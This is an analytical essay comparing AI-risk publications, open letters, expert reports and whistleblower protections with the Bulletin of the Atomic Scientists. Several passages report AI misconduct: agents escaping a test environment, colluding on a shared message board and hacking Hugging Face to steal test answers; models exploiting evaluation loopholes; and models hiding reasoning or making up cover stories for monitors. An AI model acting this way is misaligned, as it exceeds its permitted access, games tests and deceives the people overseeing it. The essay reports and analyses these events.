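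The open letter appeared on July 28 with more than 1,100 names and had nearly 1,400 by mid-September. The "right to warn" letter of 2024 was signed by 13 current and former employees. Signers of the new letter included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text, and he called it the most important open letter in years.

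The signers wanted the ability to slow down later, and did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They reasoned that a company or country that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. A company might accept a slowdown if outsiders could check that everyone else was slowing too, but the methods for checking barely exist.

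A lot happened next:

- On July 29 Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).
- In August Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested ways for the United States to start with rules at home. They had spent "the better part of a week" on them.
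- In mid-September several AI company leaders called for a slower pace. Trump showed no interest, and China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering," according to Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*
- On September 29 six companies signed a voluntary White House accord, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, described to their readers. It centers on independent audits and internal controls.

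The accord gave the signers much less than they had requested. It is a domestic agreement, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that it leaves the companies regulating themselves. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are due to hire outside auditors by December 31 and take further steps in January. Auditors could still help with pacing. Leicht thinks the most obvious way to verify a slowdown would be to put independent evaluators inside the companies, with access to their models and records.

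The letter probably deserves some credit for all this, but an accident earlier in July was a large competing cause. OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test. The breach had already alarmed many of the people who signed. It also led to the nearest thing to an actual pause in this episode: OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

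### Why the text stays short

The more a letter includes, the more reasons people have not to sign it. Hendrycks gave this as the reason for keeping the statement to 22 words. "We didn't want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions," he told the New York Times, because a long list "dilutes the message." The Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), which quotes these remarks, adds that the signers did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it.

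Critics thought the sentence left out too much. An AI professor who knew and respected many of the signers complained in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* that they had given "no tangible scenario" for how everyone might die. The Center for AI Safety listed eight kinds of risk elsewhere on its website, but the professor could see how only one of them, the use of AI to make weapons, might lead to extinction. The professor also pointed out that the center's main example, chemical weapons, was already illegal. The sentence left readers with a "generic sense of alarm" and nothing to do about it.

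Rabinowitch had made nearly the same complaint about the atomic scientists' campaign in 1951, when he called the public "half-educated." The professor is right that a warning of extinction needs an explanation, but Hendrycks wanted the sentence to show how widespread the worry was. An explanation detailed enough to satisfy the professor would have defeated that purpose by driving away signers who feared some other route to disaster.

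The pause letter failed visibly because its demand was specific. Its organizers asked for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and everyone could see that the companies ignored them. The 22-word statement is too vague for anyone to tell whether it has failed.

*Pacing the Frontier* partly got around the problem by letting signers add personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic valued American leadership for the sake of "the liberties of the free world." The three might well disagree about a treaty with China, though they all signed the same three-paragraph statement.

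### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics thought the 22-word statement did harm. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), told Popular Science that it was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm." Baker thought it distracted the public and regulators from harms AI was already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the use of stolen data. The linguist Emily Bender compared the industry's leaders to people who shout about a monster to distract everyone from their own practices, and recommended pulling off their masks, as in *Scooby-Doo*. Hendrycks replied that ignoring present harms and attending only to them would both be reckless.

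Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim about the public's attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the journal PNAS in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not adjust the analysis to suit the results. Some participants read news headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, some about harms it was causing now, and others about its benefits. Everyone then answered questions about how much various risks worried them.

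Reading headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but left their concern about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, as high as before. If the critics were right, that concern should have fallen. In every group, people worried more about the present harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the strongest version of the objection, at least for ordinary readers. Frightening headlines about AI don't seem to make people worry less about its other risks. But the experiments tested a few headlines in a survey, not years of coverage, and did not measure how legislators and editors spend their time. Baker could still be right about regulators, because a committee can't hold hearings on extinction and hiring software in the same hour.

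Campaigners and officials often raise both kinds of danger together. The examples on the red lines page include mass surveillance and child safety as well as nuclear launch decisions. In his September speech, Türk warned of existential risk and also complained that a handful of men had almost unlimited power over AI.

Bender and Baker also made an accusation about motives, which no survey of the public could settle. Executives may have liked the idea that their product was powerful enough to end the world. That explains *Pacing the Frontier* less well, because more than a thousand employees asked for tools that could hold back their own companies, though also their rivals.

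### What a letter can't do

A letter's great advantage over a magazine is that it can quickly and briefly show that many experts share a worry. The Bulletin could have published an essay by any of the employees who signed in July, but it could not have shown that over a thousand people at competing companies agreed. That agreement mattered most for the signers' purpose because each company was afraid of slowing down alone. Schulman cited creating common knowledge as a reason for signing.

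A list of signatures doesn't show how many people saw an open letter and declined to sign, so even a long list can't establish what proportion of researchers agree with it. Surveys do this better. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

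Letters are also a poor way to carry on an argument. *Pacing the Frontier* came out in July. An open letter defending AI models that anyone can download and modify appeared the same month, as Simon Willison noted on his blog. Anthropic did not sign that letter and set out its own position three days later. Readers could learn more about the disagreement from Anthropic's reply than from comparing the two lists of signatures.

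Mistakes are also hard to correct. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute had to explain, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that it wanted to pause only the training of the largest models and that products already on the market could stay there. The FAQs open with a warning that the answers do not necessarily reflect the signers' views. Two months later the professor in Freethink still described the letter as a request for a pause in "deployment." A magazine editor can clarify such a confusion with the magazine's full authority, but the institute could speak only for itself because the signers had agreed only to the letter.

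The same difficulty arises when a deadline passes. In January, somebody will have to report which governments worked on red lines, which blocked them, and whether the auditors promised for December 31 arrived. Pauling followed his petition with years of campaigning, but few signers of an AI letter will do anything similar. So far, most of the follow-up has come in articles, such as the proposals by Lifland and his colleagues and Leicht and Singer's account of the obstacles.

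## Which AI publications and expert reports come closest to the Bulletin?

Following up a letter requires someone who publishes regularly, and many people in AI do. AI Frontiers, an online magazine of expert commentary, most resembles the Bulletin in form. The International AI Safety Report has more scientific authority than any magazine, because dozens of experts write it and governments nominate others to comment on the drafts. But it does not recommend policies, whereas much of the Bulletin's commentary argues for remedies. Newsletters, forums and a news site provide some of what these two publications lack.

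### Magazines and a news site

AI Frontiers launched in April 2025. In their launch statement, AI Frontiers (2025), its founders complained that debate about AI was "fragmented across platforms and siloed within disciplines." They said experts who wanted to reach the public had to compete with the noise of social media or spend years building a following, and they offered the magazine as a quicker way to reach readers. According to AI Frontiers' *About* page, its contributors are specialists from many fields, and it selects submissions for "the importance of their ideas and accessibility of their writing." The call for submissions, AI Frontiers' *Publish an Article*, lists technical experts, academic researchers and policymakers as potential readers.

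This is close to the Bulletin's model, in which outside experts write and editors choose pieces a nonspecialist can follow. Neither of the two criteria covers accuracy, which, as at the Bulletin, seems to depend mostly on the author's reputation and the editors' care. AI Frontiers invites a wide range of viewpoints, but its backer, the Center for AI Safety, also published the 22-word statement on extinction, so a skeptic of that risk is writing for a magazine whose backer firmly disagrees.

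Transformer is a news site and newsletter for decision-makers about the politics of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. Its editor, Shakeel Hashim, previously worked at the Economist and other newsrooms and once headed communications at the Center for Effective Altruism, according to Transformer's "About" page. Hashim explained in *Welcome to Transformer 2.0* that subscribers get a weekly briefing and one or two stories from the website by email each week. The editors set out some core views about AI in *Editorial standards and ethics*, but beyond those they want a range of opinions and tell readers that the right response to the state of AI is "deep uncertainty."

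In *38.4*, an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Filan (2025) asked Hashim why AI researchers so often complain about news coverage of their work. They discussed how few resources newsrooms have for covering AI, and how differently journalists and researchers think about transformative AI. The Bulletin partly avoids this problem by having experts write and journalists edit. At Transformer, journalists do both, with help from outside contributors.

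Asterisk began in 2022 as a quarterly magazine edited by Clara Collier. It came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and it covers AI alongside subjects such as biosecurity and economic growth. It publishes interviews and long essays by researchers and journalists for educated general readers. Of the AI venues, it probably reads most like the Bulletin's own magazine.

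### Newsletters and forums

A newsletter by one or two people can come out fast, and nobody else has to approve it. Jack Clark, a former technology reporter who co-founded Anthropic, started Import AI in 2016 and has usually written it weekly. He picks new research papers, explains what the researchers did and why he thinks it matters, and ends each issue with a very short science fiction story. Many of his readers work in AI or on AI policy. They get the view of someone inside a frontier developer, but Clark has no independent editor, so they have to allow for his stake in the company themselves.

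Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, started their newsletter in 2022 under the name AI Snake Oil. They renamed it AI as Normal Technology in 2025, after an essay in which they compared AI to electricity and the internet. They expected AI to have large effects, but over decades, because companies and governments are slow to change how they work. They also thought that people could keep control of AI with fairly ordinary methods, and that drastic measures against superintelligence could do harm by concentrating power.

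Narayanan and Kapoor know AI well, and they dispute the premise of most of the open letters, that AI is a new kind of danger. The atomic scientists disagreed about policy, but none of them doubted that the bomb was a new kind of danger. An AI version of the Bulletin would have to decide how to treat experts like Narayanan and Kapoor.

LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, is the best-known forum for people who worry about superintelligence. Anyone can open an account and post, though moderators screen newcomers. Posts need no editing before they appear, so other members check them afterwards in the comments. They vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it, which lets them reward a strong argument for a conclusion they reject. Once a year they also review older posts and vote on which have held up, which few magazines do.

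The same team opened the Alignment Forum in 2018 for more technical work on making AI systems do what people intend. Only approved members can post there directly. Their posts also appear on LessWrong, where other people can comment.

The two forums are good places for specialists to test ideas, as the Bulletin was for physicists in the 1940s, but they are much worse for newcomers. Samuel Day needed a glossary at the Bulletin, and a member of Congress would need a longer one to follow a thread on the Alignment Forum. The voting also favors regulars, because members' votes count for more once they have earned many votes themselves. An unpopular view can survive on LessWrong if its author argues well, but most readers there expect AI to be dangerous.

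### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The British government chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page. AI was moving too fast for a yearly report, so the team published two shorter updates in autumn 2025. The first, in October, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second, on November 25, covered technical safeguards and risk management (Australian government, *Second key update*, 2025). The latest full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026 and runs to about 150 pages before the references.

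The writers review existing research and do no experiments of their own. They work roughly like this:

1. Bengio takes overall responsibility, and a team of more than 30 people drafts the chapters under lead writers and chapter leads.
2. Outside specialists read the early drafts on their own subjects.
3. The team puts the chapters together and sends the whole draft to three groups. One is the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members come from over 30 countries and international organizations. Another consists of senior researchers, and the last of companies and civil society groups.
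4. The writers consider the comments and decide which to accept.

Governments choose the members of the Expert Advisory Panel but do not approve the text. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line. The rules for the first edition, printed in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave Bengio the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording. He and the staff had to seek consensus first. If they failed, Bengio decided, and any panel member who still disagreed could have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

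The arrangement makes the report quicker and probably blunter than a text that dozens of diplomats have to accept. It also makes the report depend heavily on one person. The British government's AI Security Institute supplies much of the administrative staff, and the companies that review drafts include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, though the writers have full discretion over the content. The countries and organizations that nominated panel members for 2026 include China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

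For the report, Bengio recruited people who disagree with him. Kapoor was in the writing group for the 2026 edition, and Narayanan was a senior adviser, along with Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks AI could wipe out humanity. So the report brings opposed experts together more successfully than most magazines do. But these experts argue before publication, and readers get a single text, with a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual involved. Readers can't find out what Kapoor said to Hinton or whether either gave way.

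The rule against policy recommendations is the biggest difference from the Bulletin. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. They summarize what researchers know without recommending what governments should do. Richard Nephew's article on Iran wouldn't fit this rule, because its purpose was to tell readers that a particular policy would fail. But the rule has a good justification, because it lets governments with opposite policies all nominate experts to the report and lets a skeptic like Kapoor help write it without endorsing a treaty.

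The 2026 edition also covers less than the first. Bengio and his team limited it to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. They left those broader questions partly to the United Nations.

### The UN's own panel

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had recommended roughly this division of labor. It wanted the UN to run a broad assessment over several years and independent scientists to keep producing a narrow annual report on advanced AI. The UN assessment would have political legitimacy because every country would take part, but putting the scientists' report under the UN could have diluted its conclusions about risk.

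The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the UN's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, the secretary-general nominated 40, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members can share a nationality. Members serve as individuals and must disclose conflicts of interest, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. In March they elected two chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Bengio therefore helps lead both main international assessments, which makes them less independent of each other than they look.

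The panel works fast by UN standards. It published its first report in July 2026, covering seven areas from the economy to child safety. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's capabilities. The next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. Between annual reports, members can write short briefs on any subject they think urgent.

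But they started without agreed rules. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that governments could not agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution instead. At the IPCC, by contrast, a plenary of member states decides on procedures. A week after the July report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown how it would secure its independence.

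The UN panel is also not allowed to cover military uses of AI, so it can't address how AI could affect nuclear weapons, the question on which the Bulletin has the most to offer. It could not have published anything like Slovic and Lin's article.

### One incident, three treatments

The Hugging Face breach raised the question of whether people could lose control of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves.

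In February, Bengio and colleagues had warned that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. They were right, but the warning was general, and readers could not have learned from it which company would have trouble, or when.

Most of the details came out in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, published an investigation. That same week, Transformer ran *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), which summarized the main findings. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had shared a message board to cheat on their task, and around 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had missed several chances to notice, the earliest in late May. Jackson and Ford concluded that everyone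 responsible for frontier AI, including Congress, the public and AI safety researchers, was "completely unprepared for not just what's coming, but what's already here." That is a lot to conclude from one investigation, but a busy official could learn from the article in a few minutes what had happened and why it mattered.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has long reposted his work on LessWrong and writes in its style. He covered the two investigations on consecutive days. In the first post, *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he linked to half a dozen of his own earlier posts on the affair and related events, and complained that OpenAI's report quoted almost none of the models' reasoning. In the second, *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that LessWrong's readers would have rejected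 the same events in a story as "too on the nose" because they matched old predictions so closely. He noticed what the company had left out, which general reporters could easily miss. But he wrote for people who already knew the predictions, and the match impressed him partly because he had expected it.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on September 21, almost four weeks after the investigation. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long thought that loss of control would require an AI system with the wrong goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system that acts by itself.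 Its members said that stopping these agents did not prove that people could stop more capable ones. According to the brief's summary page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, they gave no probability or date for a serious loss of control. They reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but made no recommendations.

The panel was slower than Transformer and duller than Mowshowitz, but more careful than either. Unlike them, it needed forty people from around the world to agree on a definition, which governments can now use.

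Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued that the panel had left out the most important thing, OpenAI's responsibility for how its models behaved. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, they said the models had done what OpenAI built them to do. The company had given them a fixed goal, taken away the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They wanted the panel to focus on holding the company legally liable, and complained that phrases such as "willingly took the risk" made software sound like a person with motives.

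The complaint about language is fair, and the panel's disclaimer about words like "try" and "cheat" only partly answers it. The complaint about blame is weaker. The panel did say the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, and it discussed liability too, though as a remedy with difficult legal problems. A company can also be negligent in how it trains and contains a model that has learned the wrong goals, so Tucker and colleagues didn't need to treat negligence and misalignment as alternatives. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the breach mainly as a security problem and later came to blame misaligned models. This supports the panel only a little, because a company may find it easier to admit that its model was misaligned than that it was careless.

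### The venues side by side

| Venue | Who writes | Who edits or checks | How often | Main readers | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Bulletin | Mostly outside experts | Professional journalists, with advice from experts | Website all year, magazine every two months | General public and policymakers | The dangers are real and people can reduce them |
| AI Frontiers | Specialists from many fields | Its editors choose submissions | Online, article by article | Experts and policymakers | Invites many views; its backer warns of extinction |
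| Transformer | Journalists and outside contributors | Professional journalists | Two or three emails a week | Decision-makers | Some core views, debate beyond them |
| Asterisk | Researchers and journalists | Magazine editors | Began as a quarterly | Educated general readers | No single line on AI |
| Import AI | Jack Clark | No independent editor | Usually weekly | People in AI and AI policy | Clark's own |
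| AI as Normal Technology | Narayanan and Kapoor | No independent editor | Irregular | General readers and policymakers | AI is powerful but normal |
| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | Members | Moderators, commenters and votes | Daily on LessWrong | People who work on or follow AI safety | None official, but most members are worried |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 30 researchers | Specialists, nominated experts, companies and civil society | Full editions in 2025 and 2026, two updates between | Governments | No policy recommendations |
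| UN panel | 40 appointed experts | The members, without UN approval | Yearly, plus briefs | Governments and the wider public | No policy recommendations |

### Where can opposed experts answer each other?

Others already perform several of the Bulletin's functions for AI. Governments can get a summary of the evidence from Bengio's team or the UN. Specialists can test technical ideas on the forums, and people who want news and analysis can subscribe to Transformer. AI Frontiers publishes commentary by experts for people outside their field, but it is young and has nothing like the Bulletin's reputation.

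AI lacks a single general-interest outlet where experts who disagree answer each other regularly. The dispute over the Hugging Face breach is an example. In late August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel posted a "plain English" account on the social network X that described three "secret AI civilizations" rising and falling inside OpenAI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth replied there that the agents had done bad things but that Patel's language was "dangerously misleading." The next day Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, took Seth's side in his own newsletter. On another site five weeks later, Tucker and colleagues made much the same objection to the UN panel's wording.

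All of them were arguing about whether describing software as if it had intentions helps or misleads people. A determined reader could follow the links, but no editor made the two sides address each other's best points, and someone who heard only Patel's version might never learn there was a dispute. By contrast, when Barton Bernstein challenged Benjamin Wilson's account of Bethe and Garwin, the Bulletin published both of them.

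Experts with opposing views sometimes appear together in print. In 2025 Asterisk published a conversation about whether AI progress has a speed limit between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who expected AI to have much faster and larger effects than he did. Later that year it published an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The essay listed many points on which they agreed. AI Frontiers could also print exchanges like these, and its founders say they want debate. So far, though, readers can't count on finding the other side's reply in the same publication.

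Part of the difficulty is that well-known commentators no longer need a magazine. The Bulletin asks its authors for exclusive rights to first publication, which was easy to accept for a physicist in 1946 with few other ways to reach the public. Clark, Marcus, Mowshowitz and Narayanan can each reach their readers within the hour, without being edited or having an opponent's reply printed beside their work.

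## Does it matter that scientists write the warnings?

Readers might prefer a warning written by a scientist for three reasons. Scientists may know things that other people don't, people may listen to them because they built the dangerous technology, or the public may trust them more than journalists and politicians. The Bulletin's founders had all three advantages in 1945. In AI, people often have one of these advantages without the others, because those who know most are the least free to write, and many of those who built the technology have a financial stake in it.

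### What the physicists knew

The bomb physicists warned about a government project that had already built its weapon. Within months of Hiroshima, many of them left the wartime laboratories for universities, where they didn't need the army's approval to keep their jobs. But they could still go to prison for giving away secrets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which they had helped to pass, restricted nearly all information about designing and making nuclear weapons. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission had 3,000 copies of Scientific American burned because of an article by Hans Bethe about the hydrogen bomb. The magazine then printed a shorter version.

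These rules did the Bulletin less damage than one might expect, because its authors mostly needed expertise rather than secret information. A physicist could explain from general knowledge why there was no good defense against the bomb and why other countries would soon have their own. Ralph Lapp could estimate the spread of fallout without working for the commission.

Scientists' general understanding also lasts after they leave a project. Someone who left Los Alamos in 1946 would soon have known little about new warheads but could have explained fission for the rest of his life. AI researchers also have lasting general knowledge, such as how companies train models and why a model might learn to cheat on a test. But a researcher who left a frontier developer a year ago has probably never used its best current model.

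### Is AI a secret?

In 2025 Kennette Benedict, the Bulletin's former director, explained to Mecklin why young people know so little about nuclear weapons. "AI isn't a state secret," she said, whereas nuclear weapons are. The explanation works well, because a student can talk to a chatbot, read research papers and download a model to experiment with, but can't do anything similar with a warhead.

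But some of the most important facts about AI are company secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns one of these, how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. Anthropic gave METR's researchers extensive access to internal data, and they concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

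Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information before METR published. It removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, because that evidence "could accelerate other AI developers." METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether any findings depended on that evidence. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions and know that they can't check them.

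The missing details can change how a reader sees the risk. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Both "less than two" and "about two" describe 1.97 accurately, but they leave readers with quite different impressions.

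In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The difference mattered because Anthropic uses such estimates to decide how careful it has to be. Even an excellent outside scientist could not have worked out from the public version alone that the models might have crossed the threshold.

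Politicians have had the same problem. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee in the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

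The atomic bomb program treated Congress better than Anthropic treated Byrne's committee. The 1946 Act created a joint committee of senators and representatives and required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed." The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because Byrne's committee has a weaker claim on an American company than Congress had on an American agency. Still, some elected officials were allowed to know the state's atomic secrets.

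Companies don't always hold back so much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the danger of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that, with a few exceptions it noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. A likely reason for the difference is that the November evidence would also have helped a competitor. If so, the worst gaps will be in the area that worried the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

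### What can employees say?

Current employees could fill some of these gaps, but contracts have often kept them quiet. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Six of the 13 signed anonymously. Of the five who still worked at one of the companies, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name.

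The signers asked the companies for four commitments:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no taking away of vested pay as punishment for it
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization
- a culture in which employees can raise concerns openly, including with the public
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed

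They agreed that employees should protect trade secrets, at least while good internal channels existed. The concession was reasonable, but Anthropic's reason for the METR redactions shows how much it could cover.

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that he refused, putting nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after reporters covered the story. The physicists faced prison for revealing secrets, but they could not have lost their savings for criticizing General Groves.

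CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a response published by a center at Northwestern University, expresses disappointment that the letter's signers seemed "worried about a piece of paper they signed" rather than about bias, misinformation and loss of control. The letter does contain few specifics about the dangers, but people who think their contracts forbid them to describe a problem in detail have to start with the contracts.

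California responded with SB 53, which the governor approved on September 29, 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Large frontier developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, according to CalMatters's summary. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) adds that employers must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to officers and directors. Luskin (2025), in an otherwise critical article, welcomed the secure reporting channel and the duty to tell employees their rights.

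The law leaves large gaps. Its special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which excludes many of the researchers who train the models. Sayidali and her colleagues also object to the threshold for a "catastrophic" risk, more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who feared a smaller disaster would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the general law covers people who reasonably believe that someone has broken the law, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

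Several federal bills would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal employees have had such protection for decades. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill with nearly the same rules, which would also cover contractors. In October, Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky announced a separate bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies overseen by the Federal Trade Commission, which probably include most AI companies (*Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026).

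None of this does much for someone who wants to write for a magazine. SB 53 protects employees who go to the state attorney general, federal authorities or the right people inside their company, but not those who publish an essay. Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues also have to decide what to risk without knowing.

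As a result, much of the newest inside information reaches the public through reporters. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or made up a cover story for the people monitoring them. The sources disagreed about whether researchers could fix this, and some wanted to stop training new models.

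Mills could establish that the worry was common at both companies, which no single employee could have done. But readers can't tell which of her sources work on safety and which heard about the problem secondhand. Both companies replied on the record. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic pointed to a delay it had accepted in training a recent model so that it could improve security.

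Articles by scientists are a poor way to reveal new secrets, and the Bulletin never relied on them for that. A signed article suits someone who wants to explain a danger using public evidence. An investigative reporter with many sources and a good lawyer is usually better at exposing inside information.

### Are the builders advertising?

Having built something dangerous could give a person a special right, or even a duty, to warn about it. But critics of the AI industry say its leaders exaggerate the threat to make themselves sound both all-powerful and responsible, and then carry on building, a charge the Columbia Journalism Review summarized in 2023.

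AI companies have since given their critics more material. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* notes that the companies were also filing to sell shares to the public. Two Anthropic authors, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, warned in 2026 that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic disclosed at the same time that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company was adding to its own software. That figure would alarm a reader worried about losing control of AI, but it might also attract investors.

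If the warnings were only advertising, we would expect companies to avoid acting on them when doing so hurt their business. The record is mixed. Anthropic supported SB 53, according to a California Assembly analysis, while several technology industry groups opposed the bill or wanted it amended. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 over possible "critical" cybersecurity risks, which must have cost the company something. But about two weeks later, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly, with the strongest cybersecurity abilities limited at first to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to reassure Wall Street and governments at once.

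The charge that these warnings are advertising fits ordinary employees less well. Axios' *AI+* (2026) newsletter reported in February that some experts at the leading companies were quitting in protest or going public with their fears. Fortune (2026) reported that in September Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI on social media of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence." It also quoted an insider who said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," and who thought that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. Mills's anonymous sources could hardly have been promoting themselves, and several accused their own executives of being out of touch. None of this proves that the fears are correct.

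### Were the physicists any purer?

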